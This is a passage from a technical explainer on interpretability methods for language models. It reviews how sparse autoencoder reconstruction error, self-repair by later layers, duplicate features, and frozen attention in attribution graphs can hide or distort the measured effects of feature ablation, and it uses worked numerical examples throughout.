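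Restoring one feature for plural subjects at layer 18 made no difference. Restoring the 25 most important features at that layer raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and including layer 19 raised it to about 0.8. When the experimenters could choose features from layers 16 to 21, restoring the top three fully repaired the circuit.

With the errors removed, the later layers could still pick the right verb once a few features had the right values, so removing the errors had not disrupted those layers in general. When the experimenters removed the errors from four adjacent layers at a time, layers 14 to 17 mattered most, and removing errors only from layer 18 onwards did very little. This suggests that the earlier errors contain information the network uses to compute the later features, and that the errors matter less once those features exist.

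Restoring the features can't confirm this reading, because the restored values come from a run in which the model had already worked out the answer. Restoring features near the output that promote the correct verb form should help the model choose it, whether the errors normally act through those features or by a separate path. The reading also doesn't cover the error at the final layer, since no set of restored features made up for removing it.

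Even if the earlier errors do feed the later features, several kinds of content would fit:

- The errors may contain ordinary features that the dictionaries failed to learn.
- They may contain a feature that the network builds up over several layers. A dictionary trained on one layer might not recognise the unfinished version.
- They may contain weaker duplicates of features that the dictionaries did learn.

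In the follow-up, setting errors to zero did noticeably more harm than setting them to their means, while for features the choice made little difference. Some of what the errors supply may therefore be the same for every sentence of this type, and so of no use for telling singular from plural.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied what SAE errors contain, without reference to any task. It split the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it can't, then trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable features. The length of that part was also harder to predict from the activation. The paper suggests that the unpredictable part may contain fewer features that the original dictionary had not yet learned.

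If a dictionary has no feature for a concept, the error contains the activation's whole component along that concept's direction. That component is a linear function of the activation, so the missed concept should appear in the part of the error that can be predicted linearly from the activation, and a larger dictionary might capture it. The unpredictable part may be something that no dictionary of this type can capture, in which case better SAEs would shrink the error without eliminating it.

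### When ablating the top features changes nothing

The first row of the example, in which suppression has no effect, may have a real counterpart in transcoders. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features that fire together across the layers of Gemma-2-2B. With SAEs on the residual stream, they could use these groups to change the model's answers. When a prompt asked for a word in French, for example, ablating the French group and amplifying the German group produced the German word. This kind of switch worked 98% of the time across the translation prompts.

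With transcoders, the same switch worked only 27% of the time, and Deng and colleagues found groups with a causal effect for only seven of their 11 words. On some prompts, ablating essentially all of the top-activated features did not change the output. They attribute the poor results at least in part to relevant information in the reconstruction error.

That explanation is plausible, and their SAE experiments support it indirectly. In these experiments, Deng and colleagues replaced each layer's activation with the SAE's output. This removed the reconstruction error, so it could not carry any part of "French" that the SAE had missed. The 98% was therefore measured in a network without that route, and the switch might work less often with the errors kept.

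But the two experiments differ in other ways. Ablating transcoder features leaves the residual stream in place, and attention can copy the words of the prompt from it to the token where the model answers. The model might therefore translate correctly even if the transcoders had no reconstruction error. The method also selects only the five most strongly activated features at each token, so any other active features keep running. Finally, the transcoder groups were large and overlapped heavily, which would make switching between languages harder.

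A direct test would repeat the ablations with the transcoders' errors dropped and compare the output with that of the unedited transcoders. If removing the top features then changed the output, the error had been compensating for their absence. If removing them still made no difference, the residual stream or the remaining features would be the likelier explanation. Deng and colleagues don't report this comparison.

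### Claims that survive a large error

A positive result is still valid whatever the reconstruction error contains. If suppressing a few features changes the output while the error stays in place, and suppressing random features doesn't, then the chosen features contributed to the output. The agreement and biography experiments both gave results of this kind. If anything, such a result is harder to get when the error holds part of the concept.

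A null result is inconclusive, because the reconstruction error may hold enough of the concept to sustain the behaviour. Even an SAE that explains 99% of the variance could easily miss the 1.5 units that cancel the whole effect of suppression in the example. If the activation has a squared length of 1,000, those units account for only $1.5^2/1000$, or about 0.2% of it.

Suppressing every known feature for a concept is not enough to show that the concept has been removed. Those features are off, and the behaviour may have stopped on the tested prompts, but the concept may still be in the activation. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that suppressed behaviour could return while the targeted features stayed suppressed, mainly through the reconstruction error.

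The size of a suppression effect measures how much the features contribute, which can be less than the whole concept contributes. If a later layer responds to the concept in proportion to its strength, suppressing the features in the example removes 70% of the response, which is correct for the features but too low for the concept. Comparisons between layers are even riskier. Li and Subramani's SAEs, for example, missed far more of the variance at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B than at layer 0. If suppressing a concept's features has a smaller effect at layer 22, the network may rely on the concept less there, or the SAE may have captured less of it.

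## When later layers or duplicate features hide an effect

Like the reconstruction error, later layers and duplicate features can sustain a behaviour after a researcher suppresses its features. Later layers can offset the loss by changing their output, which researchers call self-repair, and duplicate features can carry the same information. Both make the measured effect too small, which is the last error listed in the earlier table of directions.

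### Self-repair in layers and attention heads

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. They compared the total fall in the logit of the model's top answer with the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that logit if no other layer changes.

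The total should be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose an input. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues added up how much every later layer's direct effect changed. For an ablation of the attention output at layer $k$, this compensatory effect is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \big[\text{DE}_{\text{abl}}(a^l) - \text{DE}(a^l)\big] + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \big[\text{DE}_{\text{abl}}(m^l) - \text{DE}(m^l)\big].$$

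Here $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the attention and MLP outputs at layer $l$, DE is the direct effect in the intact model, and $\text{DE}_{\text{abl}}$ is the direct effect after the ablation. The MLP sum starts at $k$ because each layer's MLP runs after its attention.

At the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that had been adding 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct and compensatory effects explained 92% of the variance.

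Some of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit, but lower it less once the layer they counteract is removed. At layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from these MLPs.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original direct effect, so ablating the head raised the right token's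 logit.

Part of the repair needs no later layer at all. Just before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. A head's output often points partly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream. The divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains is scaled up:

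$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rescaling made up for about 30% of each head's direct effect, on average across many layers, on the tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda limited each value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

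A margin is less sensitive to rescaling than a single logit. Rescaling by 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.09 to a margin of 4.5.

### Backups and counterweights

A later component can compensate for a suppressed feature by starting to raise the margin or by no longer lowering it. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the margin and everything else, except one later component, adds 2.

| Later component | It adds, before → after suppression | Margin, before → after | Measured loss |
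|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't respond | 0 → 0 | 5 → 2 | 3 |
| Backup | 0 → 2 | 5 → 4 | 1 |
| Counterweight | −2 → 0 | 3 → 2 | 1 |

The measured loss is 1 with either the backup or the counterweight. With the backup, this understates the feature's contribution to the intact model's margin by 2, because all 3 units counted towards it. With the counterweight, the feature's net contribution to that margin was 1, so the loss is too small only as a measure of what the feature writes into the stream.

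Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that counterweights explain most of what looks like repair. They tested four models on whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in those neurons by degrees, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through no information ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). They modelled the contribution of each later direction $r$ as a straight line:

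$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$ and responds in proportion at every dose, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

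That is good evidence against a single threshold, but each point is an average over many prompts, and the averages could still look like a line if each prompt had its own threshold. The proportion of counterweights also depends on which directions were selected, and Ahmad and colleagues chose ones that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to renormalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are shares of different quantities, so they don't directly contradict each other. Ahmad and colleagues also measured a margin, which may explain some of the gap.

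### What carries over to sparse features

None of these experiments suppressed an SAE feature. The mechanisms should carry over, because later layers read the residual stream and get the same input whether the missing vector came from a head or a feature. But compensation seems to depend on what is removed. In an image model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that it depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

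The percentages probably don't carry over to single features, because a layer or a head writes many features at once and one feature usually accounts for much less of the stream. If a feature's contribution is at right angles to the rest and makes up 4% of the final stream's squared length, removing it shortens the stream by about 2%, which gives the ratio of 1.02 in the example. If it makes up 0.4%, the ratio is only 1.002.

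A feature's direct effect is easy to compute as $f_i\,(d_i \cdot w)/S$, where $w$ is the vector the network uses to read off the answer's logit. The direct effect is most useful near the output. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so we learn little about a feature in layer 3 by comparing the two. They also left open whether later layers restore missing features as well as missing logits.

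### Duplicate features

Self-repair happens after the suppressed layer, whereas duplicate features can be in the same dictionary and already active before the researcher changes anything. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that in standard ReLU SAEs, 26.1% of the ten most dominant features belonged to a pair whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

If two features both have an activation of 4 and their unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.7, together they extend 4 + 2.8 = 6.8 units along the first direction. Suppressing the first feature leaves 2.8 units, or 41%, which may be enough for a later layer to respond as before. But a feature's near-duplicate could be off on the input being tested, because the encoder directions of the dominant pairs had an average similarity of only 0.428.

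How an SAE divides a concept into features also depends on the training run. One feature in an SAE may be split over several in another SAE trained on the same layer, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests replacements built from several features. Suppressing one feature may therefore have a small effect because that SAE split the concept across several features.

### Name features in GPT-2

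Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, looked for redundancy by suppressing features together. The paper used the same task as Li and Janson's prompts about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name of the person who receives the object. Munigety trained an SAE on the last token's activation at layer 9 of GPT-2 small and found features that fired strongly when a particular name was the answer.

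Suppressing one of these features lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67 when the answer was that feature's name, and had almost no effect otherwise. Suppressing fifteen together left 98.4% of answers correct. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways and that the features contribute but are not necessary.

The joint result is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because the ten features that Munigety lists each correspond to a different name. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", suppressing all ten removes the "Mary" feature and nine others that have little effect there. If the 16 names are equally common and each feature affects only its own name, suppressing $k$ features should lower the average by about $0.67k/16$.

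| Features suppressed | Measured logit difference | Expected if each affects only its own name | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.67 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 3.58 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 3.50 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.29 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 3.08 if all have different names | 98.4% |

For up to ten features, the simple calculation is approximately right without assuming any redundancy. The last five make no difference, perhaps because they have weaker effects or belong to names already covered. The accuracy result is also unsurprising, because a loss of 0.67 rarely reverses a difference of 3.7.

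Suppressing a feature leaves about 3 units of logit difference on its own prompts, so something else must supply most of the difference. The source could be other features at the same token, or later attention heads that copy the name from earlier in the sentence. A direct test of redundancy would be to choose one name and suppress every feature that fires for it.

Suppressing features together can have a large effect when they serve the same task. On one task in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, suppressing nine features at the last token lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%.

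Munigety's rewording test is more informative about single features. Changing the sentence to "it was Tom who handed a pen to" left the features' activations nearly as high as before, but the average loss from suppressing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. (The 0.89 is the baseline for this test, higher than the 0.67 in the main one.) For the "Sid" feature, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Other routes may contribute more to the output in the new wording, or later layers may respond less to the feature. The test doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a feature with a small effect in one kind of sentence can have a large effect in another.

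### Steering instead of ablation

If duplicates can hide the effect of removing a feature, a researcher might strengthen the feature instead. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma 3 4B represents its default Assistant character and the personas it plays. They argue that ablating one feature often fails because other features carry the same information and the model can recompute it at another token. In a preliminary check, for which they give no figures, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they had already associated with it.

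They therefore used steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, f_{\max}\, d,$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in their data and $\alpha$ is 2 or −2. They applied this at every token. Some features made a persona break off and comment as the Assistant, an effect that ablation might well have missed.

Danilov and colleagues are right that duplicates don't block steering. But steering shows what a direction can do, whereas suppression is supposed to show what the model was using it for. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, a peak of 10 and a gain of 0.5 logits per unit. Ablation removes its contribution of 2 logits, while steering at $\alpha = 2$ adds 10 logits if the gain stays constant. On an input where the feature is off, ablation changes nothing and steering still adds 10 logits.

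Their own results include cases like this. Steering against 11 features associated with narrative writing produced Assistant-like behaviour. Nine of the 11 had less than 1% of their activity in the Assistant setting, so they can hardly be producing the Assistant's voice there. Saying that the voice depends on these features staying off is a claim about what would happen if something turned them on.

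Danilov and colleagues also steered with random directions, 50 at each of three layers. Of these, 36, 30 and 20 had effects consistent enough to pass the test applied to real features. None of the random directions evoked the Assistant, so the kind of effect is informative even though the presence of an effect isn't. The researchers acknowledge that steering takes the model off-distribution, and they draw conclusions only from the direction and consistency of its effects. Suppressing a feature's duplicates along with the feature would test more directly than steering whether they hid its ordinary role.

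### Stopping French without removing it

A single feature can sometimes control a behaviour without any duplicate taking over. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French. The model could still understand French, and its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, held up.

The study concludes that such interventions change what a model tends to output but leave its knowledge intact. The loss of French production is good evidence that writing French depends on the feature. The model still understood French, so the edit did not remove the language, but this null result does not show that the feature plays no part in comprehension. Other features might compensate for its loss. Some of the French could also be in the reconstruction error, which edits to the features cannot change,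 as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out in its own work with SAEs on Gemma 3.

A toy network can show where such information goes. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small autoencoder that compresses 16 known features into four dimensions. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions. They then trained the network to stop outputting B, first with the encoder fixed. Unlike suppression during a forward pass, this training changes the network's weights.

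They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input with B gets a higher score than one without it, counting ties as half. Training lowered this to 0.505, about chance. Restoring a single number, the bias on B's output, raised it to 0.815, so the signal had still been there, but below the threshold at which the output turns on.

When Samanta and colleagues took the absolute value of the hidden score, B's output rose, but it tended to be larger on inputs without B than on inputs with it, and AUROC fell to 0.159. The larger output alone would have been misleading, so a claim to have recovered a suppressed feature needs testing on inputs that lack it.

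With a fixed encoder, the information survives by construction. When the encoder could also change, restoring the bias no longer worked (0.501), and a linear classifier trained on the hidden state did little better than chance. A more flexible classifier still detected B with an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression.

Suppressing an SAE feature at run time is closer to the fixed-encoder case because it changes no weights and leaves every earlier layer intact. If information then disappears from the output, that is not evidence that the network has lost it.

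### Telling an unimportant feature from a compensated one

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Several measurements can narrow down the answer for a sparse feature. The feature has to be active on the test inputs, because otherwise ablating it changes nothing. The output measure should be a margin, because accuracy can stay the same even when the margin shrinks.

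Near the output, the researcher can start with the direct effect. If a feature contributes 3 units towards the answer but suppressing it removes only 1, something offset the other 2. Comparing the later layers' contributions with and without suppression shows whether a backup contributed more or a component opposing the answer contributed less. In earlier layers, the direct effect may be close to zero for important and unimportant features alike, so the activations of later features are more useful. If they change and the answer doesn't, the feature affected something the model didn't need for that input. If nothing later changes, a duplicate may have kept the signal strong enough, or the feature may not matter.

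Suppressing the suspected duplicates together can separate those two possibilities. Let $L(A)$ and $L(B)$ be the losses from suppressing each feature alone:

| What the behaviour needs | $L(A)$ | $L(B)$ | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A joint loss greater than $L(A) + L(B)$ suggests that each feature compensated when only the other was suppressed. The word "redundancy" doesn't reliably identify this pattern, because some studies use it for the opposite one. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites earlier tests on 20 pairs of related features in a model of cell biology, where joint effects were always smaller than the sum of the separate ones. With that kind of overlap, adding the separate effects overstates the joint effect, but neither separate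 effect is hidden.

If the duplicates are too numerous to list, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing the whole direction. In its language model, ablating a single unit's output changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of prediction loss), which it attributes to training having spread each feature over many units. For a unit-length direction $d$, the edit is

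$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d.$$

This removes everything along $d$, including the parts in the reconstruction error and in contributions from earlier layers, so it tests the direction rather than the SAE feature. It can also damage anything else that uses the direction. In Samanta and colleagues' network, removing B's direction raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

A feature that fires during a task is probably unimportant for that task if suppressing it barely changes later activations and suppressing its likely duplicates too does not increase the loss. If later activations do change, later layers may be compensating for the suppressed feature, and freezing those layers can show how much of the effect they were hiding.

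## Experiments that separate the feature route from the others

A researcher can freeze part of a network by saving the values it computed on an ordinary run and writing them back in on a later run, so that this part can't respond to whatever has changed. The frozen part can be later layers, a learned skip path, a reconstruction error or a group of features. The change can then travel only by the routes that remain.

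### Freezing one route at a time

Suppose a feature in layer 5 supplies 4 of the 5 units that the residual stream has along some direction. A skip transcoder describes the MLP in layer 6. Its skip path adds half of the stream's value $x$ along that direction, and its one feature adds $\text{ReLU}(x - 3)$. With $x = 5$, the stream after layer 6 contains 5 + 2.5 + 2 = 9.5 units. Five forward passes show how the effect of the layer 5 feature divides between the routes:

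1. Run the prompt unchanged, and save the outputs of the skip path and the layer 6 feature.
2. Suppress the layer 5 feature and let everything else respond.
3. Suppress it with the skip path frozen at its saved output.
4. Suppress it with the layer 6 feature frozen instead.
5. Suppress it with both frozen.

| Pass | Stream | Skip path | Layer 6 feature | Sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unchanged | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 9.5 | |
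| 2. Nothing frozen | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 3. Skip path frozen | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 4. Layer 6 feature frozen | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 5. Both frozen | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 |

Freezing the skip path reduces the loss from 8 to 6, so the skip path carries 2 units of the effect. The layer 6 feature carries another 2, and the remaining 4 go straight along the residual stream.

The reverse experiment leaves the layer 5 feature on and gives a single route the value it had in pass 2. Setting the layer 6 feature to 0 lowers the sum from 9.5 to 7.5, a loss of 2, which matches the first answer. The two answers can differ if a later component applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and running both experiments is the only way to notice this. For example, a later neuron might output the amount by which the sum exceeds 7. Its output falls from 2.5 to 0 in both pass 2 and pass 4, so the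 layer 6 feature appears to carry nothing in the freezing experiment. In the reverse experiment, the output falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so the same feature appears to carry 2.

A real transcoder also has a reconstruction error at layer 6, which is one more route to freeze, as Li and Subramani did.

Passes 3 and 4 create off-distribution states. In pass 3, the skip path outputs 2.5, which corresponds to $x = 5$, but the layer 6 feature is off, which normally happens only when $x$ is 3 or less. No input produces both, so part of the measured loss may come from spoofing.

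Freezing later layers also shows self-repair. In the earlier example, freezing the later component raises the measured loss from 1 to 3, whether that component is a backup or a counterweight.

Features that write to several layers make freezing harder. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Subtracting such a feature at every layer during a single run can count its effect twice. For example, the edit at layer 2 may change what the MLP in layer 3 computes, and the edit at layer 3 then removes the feature's contribution again. To avoid this, they use constrained patching, which calculates the edited MLP outputs once, from the clean run, and holds a range of layers at those values. Layers after the range run normally. This method overwrites any knock-on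 effects inside the range, so the result depends on where the range ends.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) encountered a similar problem in GPT-2 small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Editing attention heads in layer 9 changed the activations in layer 10, so repeating the edit there could be wrong. They therefore calculated all the edits in advance and inserted them together.

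### Patching the features, then everything else

Freezing shows which route an effect takes. To find out whether the chosen features carry a particular fact, such as whose name is the answer, a researcher can take their values from a counterfactual prompt that differs only in that fact. Let $h$ and $h^*$ be the activations on the original and counterfactual prompts, and let $S$ be the chosen features. Two edits divide the difference between them:

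$$h_{\text{features}} = h + \sum_{i \in S}(f_i^* - f_i)\,d_i, \qquad h_{\text{rest}} = h^* - \sum_{i \in S}(f_i^* - f_i)\,d_i.$$

One edit changes only the chosen features, and a second changes everything except them. The researcher inserts each edit into a run on the original prompt. If the first edit switches the answer, the features are sufficient for the switch at that location. If the second edit fails to switch it, the features are necessary for the switch there.

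Features can fail yes-or-no tests of both sufficiency and necessity and still affect the margin. In the earlier margin example, the skip path contributes 3.0 and the features 1.5. Suppose the counterfactual prompt reverses both signs, so that a full swap takes the margin from 4.5 to −4.5. Patching only the features gives 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5, which leaves the answer the same, so the features are not sufficient to switch it. Patching everything else gives −3.0 + 1.5 = −1.5, which switches the answer, so the features are not necessary either. They still account for a third of the change in margin.

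Makelov and colleagues test a whole dictionary in a slightly different way. For sufficiency, they replace the activation $a$ with its reconstruction $\hat a$ and drop the error. For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep the error, using the mean activation $\bar a$ as filler:

$$a' = \bar a + (a - \hat a).$$

If the error contains nothing the task needs, this edit should do as much harm as replacing the whole activation with its mean. If the dictionary missed something, the model should do better than that. The score compares the two drops in the logit difference $m$:

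$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{mean}} - m_{\text{edit}}|}{|m_{\text{mean}} - m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the name prompts was about 3.3. If mean ablation lowered it to 0.3 and the feature edit lowered it only to 0.9, the score would be 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, and we could attribute the remaining 0.2 to the reconstruction error.

A reference dictionary built from labels provided the standard for a good score. It had a feature for each possible recipient, each possible giver and each order of the two names. Each feature was the average activation over prompts with that label, minus the overall average. This dictionary did well on both tests. SAEs trained on the name prompts did clearly worse, and those trained on general web text did worse still.

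The researchers also edited individual features. An algorithm removed or added up to $k$ features to bring the activation as close as possible to the counterfactual one, and the researchers checked whether the model then made the same prediction as with the full counterfactual activation. With the reference dictionary, exchanging one feature for another gave the same prediction more than 80% of the time. With SAEs trained on the name prompts, editing a few features could change the order of the names, but could change the recipient only slightly. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 features or more, and they performed about as well as a dictionary of random directions. That comparison is a bit unfair to the web-text SAEs, because the random dictionary learned its activations from the name prompts.

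Agreement rates like these need a baseline with no edit. For the giver's name, the unedited model already agreed with the full swap on most prompts, so a high rate there is weak evidence about the features.

### Removing features and adding them to a model without any

Patching one activation tests one prediction. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, tested necessity and sufficiency over whole solutions, thousands of tokens long. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model for mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained further on the written reasoning of a larger model. A transcoder adapter is a transcoder that learns only the difference between the two models' MLPs:

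$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x).$$

The base MLP is a skip path here because it receives the same input as the features and runs whether or not they fire. Its weights were fixed before the features existed, so, unlike in LSTR, training could not shift computation between the MLP and the features.

Turning every feature off leaves what Hu and colleagues call the hybrid, a model with the reasoning model's attention and embeddings but the base model's MLPs. It still writes coherent solutions, averaging about 1,200 tokens, but it almost never hesitates, so it can serve as a baseline for hesitation. If adding features to the hybrid makes it hesitate, the attention weights can't already have been producing that behaviour by themselves.

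The adapter has about 229,000 features across 28 layers. Hu and colleagues picked out 4,812 hesitation output features, which promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and 811 template features, which fire mainly at fixed positions in the formatting around the prompt. They removed these two groups from the full adapter, then added them to the hybrid, and counted how often the model wrote "wait".

| Adapter features running | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
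|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |
| None (the hybrid) | Close to 0 |
| Template features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation output features only | 1.5 |
| Both groups only | 8.2 |

Removing both groups also shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that hesitation fell partly because they selected the larger group for promoting these words. Adding the groups is a more informative test. Adding them separately brought the rate to 0.2 and 1.5, but adding them together brought it to 8.2, so most of the effect appears only when both are present. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

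The hesitation rate of 8.2 is higher than the full adapter's 5.5, so the other 224,000 or so features must reduce hesitation on balance. This is another case where adding features lowers the measured quantity. When Hu and colleagues also added about 5,000 features that fire just before hesitation words, the rate fell to the full adapter's level without a change in length. They suggest that these features vary the wording.

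Removing both groups left accuracy unchanged on MATH500, AMC23 and GPQA Diamond. On the fourth benchmark, AIME25, which is the hardest mathematics test, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. Much of the hesitation therefore seems to add length without improving the answers, at least on the easier problems.

The hybrid is an imperfect baseline for accuracy because it already scores moderately higher than the base model on some of the mathematics tests. The changed attention and embeddings therefore account for part of the gain. The full adapters are also an imperfect upper reference point, since they typically recover only 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

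Hu and colleagues then tried to suppress the same features in the reasoning model itself. Its MLPs don't contain the adapter's features as separate parts, so they ran the adapter alongside the model and subtracted the features' output. Subtracting all of it made the text incoherent, possibly because the encoder received inputs unlike its training data. Subtracting half shortened the responses and lowered accuracy slightly more than removing the features from the adapter did. This result is consistent with the adapter experiment, but the edit was cruder.

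### Attribution graphs

The experiments so far need a group of features to test. Candidates can come from an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each active feature influences every later one on a given prompt. Hu and colleagues used such a graph to find their two groups. The model had correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was 70, and the most likely next word was "Wait". The main influences on "Wait" were features that promote hesitation words, which received input from template features.

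Tracing influence would be simple if everything between two features were linear, and a transformer has three obstacles to this. Ameisen and colleagues remove each of them for the prompt they are studying:

- **MLPs:** the features of the cross-layer transcoder replace the MLPs, and a constant error vector makes up the difference from the true outputs.
- **Normalisation:** the graph keeps the LayerNorm divisor at its value on this prompt, so the division becomes multiplication by a constant.
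- **Attention:** a head's output at a token is a weighted average of linear functions of the stream at other tokens. The weights, called the attention pattern, depend nonlinearly on the stream, so the graph freezes them too.

The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from the source's decoder to the target's encoder. The target's input, before its threshold applies, is the sum of such terms over all earlier features, token embeddings and errors, apart from any constants. If two features with activations of 4 and 2 have weights of 0.5 and −0.25, they contribute 2 and −0.5 to that sum.

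With its error terms, this linear version reproduces the model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for. Without the error terms, and with attention and normalisation running as usual, the largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model matched the model's top token on only half of the test prompts.

Freezing attention makes the graph miss the effects a feature has by changing where a head attends. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the word "Sally" and adds 4 units because of it, so full attention would add 5. A feature that doubles what the head reads from "Sally" raises the 4 to 8, and the graph shows this as an influence. A different feature might lower the attention from 80% to 20%, which would reduce the 4 to 1. The graph shows no influence from that feature through this head, because the attention stays fixed at 80%.

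Ameisen and colleagues give a real example with the same name. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attends to it because the word before it matches the final "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text after "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

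Missing edges are therefore weak evidence that there was no influence. Hu and colleagues saw no meaningful influence from the proposed answer, 70, on the word "Wait", and no features that checked the answer. If their graph held attention fixed, as is standard, the answer could still have affected the prediction by changing where the model attended.

### Checking a graph by suppression

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by suppressing features in the original model, as they did for the Michael Jordan prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95 for 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the later features for the sum's last digit, but not most of those for its approximate size, and the model answered 98. This result fits a graph in which separate paths compute the last digit and the approximate size.

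These checks usually keep attention frozen as well, so they can't detect the effects missing from the graph. They are also almost certain to confirm the direct edges, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. A direct edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect, and the check measures that same effect. A more informative test is whether suppressing A also changes C when the graph shows A acting on C through B.

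The checks can also overstate a path's effect. In most of the case studies, the researchers used negative clamps and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so the results can show that a path exists but not how much it normally contributes.

In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues set each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts to zero. The graph's influence scores for pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the later feature. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the linear version. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over the following layers, especially in size. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is part of the cause. Graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains.

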